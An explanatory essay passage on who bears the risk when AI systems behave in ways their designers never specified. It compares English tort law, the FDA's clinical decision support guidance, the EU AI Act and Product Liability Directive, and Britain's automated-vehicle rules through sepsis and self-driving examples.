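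Burton and colleagues suggest using simulation to find cases for discussion, by searching for situations in which harm is likely whatever the car does and replaying them with different speeds or distances. They would exclude the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle must hit either five people or one. Designers try to prevent such dilemmas through cautious driving, and the right response in real traffic depends on details that the puzzle leaves out.

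For a system that advises on sepsis treatment, a team of clinicians and engineers could decide how much a patient's history should affect the advice, and what to do about busy doctors who stop questioning it. The team might require the system to prompt for information about swelling before it recommends a large volume of fluid.

The method has limits, some of which Burton and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't deal with responsibility for what happens after the design stage, and discussions need a time limit to keep up with the technology. Ideally a regulator would oversee the discussions, which would be a major change for most regulators.

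Agreement within a team also doesn't make its answer right. Two panels of intensive-care doctors could each reach a consistent view and still recommend opposite approaches to fluid, since current guidelines accept both. A team can't settle a case that nobody raises, and a simulator produces only situations built from what its programmers put in. Reflective equilibrium is most useful for conflicts that people would resolve easily once they noticed them. If someone had asked Waymo's engineers whether waiting for children should come before making way for their bus, they would probably have agreed quickly.

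### When software cannot commit a tort

Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, usually governs compensation. Burton and colleagues use English law as their example. If a hospital doctor negligently injures a patient, the doctor is liable, and so is the hospital as her employer, even if it did nothing wrong. The hospital's responsibility, called vicarious liability, depends on an employee having committed a tort, and software cannot commit one because it is not a legal person.

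If a careless senior colleague had made the recommendation in the sepsis example, the hospital would have been liable for the colleague's negligence, even though the doctor who followed the advice had acted reasonably. When the AI Clinician makes the same recommendation, the doctor has not committed a tort, and software cannot commit one. The family could still sue the hospital for its own negligence in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the system. But a hospital that followed the manufacturer's instructions is rarely at fault, and a hospital is liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen.

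The family could also sue the manufacturer. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't require proof of fault, but the product must be less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. Burton and colleagues list several difficulties:

- The Act probably covers software only if the manufacturer supplies it on a physical medium such as a disc.
- A court is unlikely to find a product defective if it meets the regulator's safety standards.
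- The manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its hands, as it might in a system that goes on learning.
- It has another defence if nobody could have been expected to discover the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

A negligence claim would avoid some of these difficulties, but the family would have to prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Burton and colleagues think the courts would probably tolerate the semantic gap if a system brings large social benefits and the manufacturer has made it as safe as reasonably possible.

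### Treating the system as an employee

Burton and colleagues propose a law under which courts would treat an autonomous system as a person only for the purpose of making its user liable. The system would not gain rights, own property or be able to sue. They want tort law to be "tech neutral", so that it neither encourages nor discourages a new technology that is as safe as the old method.

Suppose a hospital's negligent staff injure ten patients a year, and the hospital pays each of them £100,000, or £1 million in total. Suppose also that an AI system replacing those staff would injure 12 patients a year through errors that would count as negligence in a person, but that the hospital itself would be at fault in only two cases. The hospital would then pay £200,000, so it would save £800,000 by choosing the more dangerous option. Under the proposed law, it would pay £1.2 million, and would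 have a reason to switch only if the system saved it more than £200,000 in other ways.

Burton and colleagues object to making manufacturers pay for everything, even though manufacturers write the specification, because a user could then escape liability by replacing employees with machines. Manufacturers would probably raise their prices to cover the claims, which would weaken the incentive to replace employees. But a careless hospital might pay the same price as a careful one, and so have little financial reason to monitor the system well.

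The proposal, however, compensates only for errors that would be negligent in a person. If reasonable doctors disagree about a dose, a court would probably not find a human doctor negligent for recommending it, so the family would still receive nothing. The law would treat software and staff alike, but patients would continue to bear part of the risk from an incomplete specification.

Liability is also unclear when software does work that no person did before. The Epic model, for example, recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, which no nurse does. If a hospital had to pay for every case that an alert missed, it might be legally safer without one. Burton and colleagues say that lawmakers should avoid creating claims that would not exist against people or other technologies. Courts would therefore have to decide which human job, if any, a tool had taken over.

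### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, is the FDA's current guidance on which advisory software is exempt. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four criteria in a binding statute. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

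The FDA recommends that developers list the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and have the software warn the clinician if a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The inputs should not omit material information. Software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and automation bias increases under time pressure. The National Law Review points out that many healthcare settings might count as time-critical.

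The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. The AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device too, because it recommends a particular dose for patients who may need treatment urgently.

If software is exempt, the FDA does not review it as a device, and the clinician becomes the main safeguard against whatever the specification omits. A list of the software's inputs can help her if she reads it and remembers it at the bedside. For example, if she sees that a program that advises on fluids uses only blood tests, she can work out that it ignores swollen legs. If she reviews the advice reasonably and still misses the problem, the patient bears the harm. If the software is regulated as a device, more of the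 burden falls on the manufacturer, which must meet the FDA's requirements. The guidance does not settle who pays compensation in either case.

### The purpose a provider declares

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Like ISO's definition of intended functionality, this definition treats what the provider wrote down as what the provider intended.

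If the instructions for the drip program told nurses to examine each patient before changing the fluid, using it without an examination would fall outside its intended purpose. But if the sales brochure promised that nurses could skip routine examinations, that promise would also help define the intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to consider what the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when they assess risks. Nurses who are short of time may well skip an examination, so the instruction alone should not excuse the provider from assessing that risk.

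Lawmakers have since given the provider's stated purpose more weight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the definition of a safety component, a category that can make an AI system high-risk. According to its introductory text, a system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended only for convenience, efficiency or assisting users are excluded. A provider may therefore be able to influence which duties apply by how it describes a product, although software that is itself a medical device can be high-risk on other grounds.

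Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The duties may change again for medical AI, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical-device law and the list of product laws attached to the AI Act.

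Until these duties apply, the AI Act does little to move the risk of an incomplete specification away from hospitals and patients. Once they do, providers will have to manage risks from the intended use and from foreseeable misuse, but a hospital that uses a system in any other way will bear more of the risk itself. The Act gives injured patients no right to compensation, so they would have to seek it under liability law.

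### Software as a defective product

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), deals directly with compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must have it in their national law by that date, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. A patient harmed in 2027 by software that was already on the market in November 2026 may have to rely on the old rules.

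The directive removes several obstacles that Burton and colleagues found in English law. Software counts as a product, whether or not it comes on a disc. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, so it can be defective even if it does exactly what its specification requires. Courts must also consider the product's ability to keep learning. According to the introductory text, published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

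A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control includes changes by others that the manufacturer authorised. If a company sold a sepsis model in Europe and allowed hospitals to retrain it on their own patients' data, it would probably remain liable for any resulting defect. A hospital that substantially modified a product without such permission and put it into service could itself be liable as a manufacturer.

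Patients normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Patients do not have to explain how the AI works. This would help the family in the sepsis example, but they would still need evidence that the fluid was a likely cause of death in a man who was already very ill.

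The defence for defects that nobody could have discovered also survives, though member states may restrict it. Izquierdo Grau calls it one of the pillars of product liability law in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. It depends on whether the most advanced knowledge available anywhere could have revealed the defect, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Designers who forgot about swollen legs could not use the defence, because any intensive-care doctor could have told them. It would be more useful to a manufacturer whose system behaved in a way that no existing test could have revealed, and the patient would then bear the loss.

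The directive therefore places most of the risk of unspecified behaviour on manufacturers, if the system counts as a product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* explains that the directive covers software delivered as an online service but not a genuine service, and that the EU's Court of Justice has not yet settled how to distinguish the two. The directive does not change English law, since Britain has left the EU.

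### The careful and competent driver

Britain's rules for automated vehicles compare them with human drivers instead of listing all the behaviour required. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. These must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. In the *Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government calls the first aim a "safety ambition".

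This standard can apply to behaviour that no engineer thought to specify. A regulator could use it to find fault with the Cruise car for moving off after it hit a woman, without identifying a rule the car had broken. Engineers have more difficulty using the standard beforehand, because they have to work out what such a driver would do and turn that into software.

The government published a draft of the principles for consultation in June 2026. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test for automated lane-keeping systems, which would have to drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. The British draft instead lists ten principles, such as behaving predictably and adapting to the weather.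 It sets no numerical target, because early deployments would be too small to show whether vehicles had met one.

The draft principles leave much of the intended behaviour unspecified. One requires vehicles to obey traffic laws and road markings, and another requires "contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm. The draft does not rank these requirements, so it does not settle whether a car should cross a solid line to pass an obstacle. It does rule out some trade-offs between groups of road users, since vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

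The standard is not yet fully in operation. The official online text of the Act marks section 2 as prospective (not yet in force), and the June document was still a draft. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* explains that authorisation will change who is responsible for a crash once the system is running. Under the draft, the company that the regulator holds responsible for a vehicle must ensure that the vehicle meets the principles, and therefore bears the regulatory risk of whatever its engineers left out.

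A separate 2018 law on compensation makes the vehicle's insurer liable to people injured when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian does not have to find the missing rule in the software or prove that someone was negligent in leaving it out. Burton and colleagues point out that this law depends on compulsory motor insurance and covers only vehicles, so it would not help the family of a patient whose doctor had reasonably followed bad advice.
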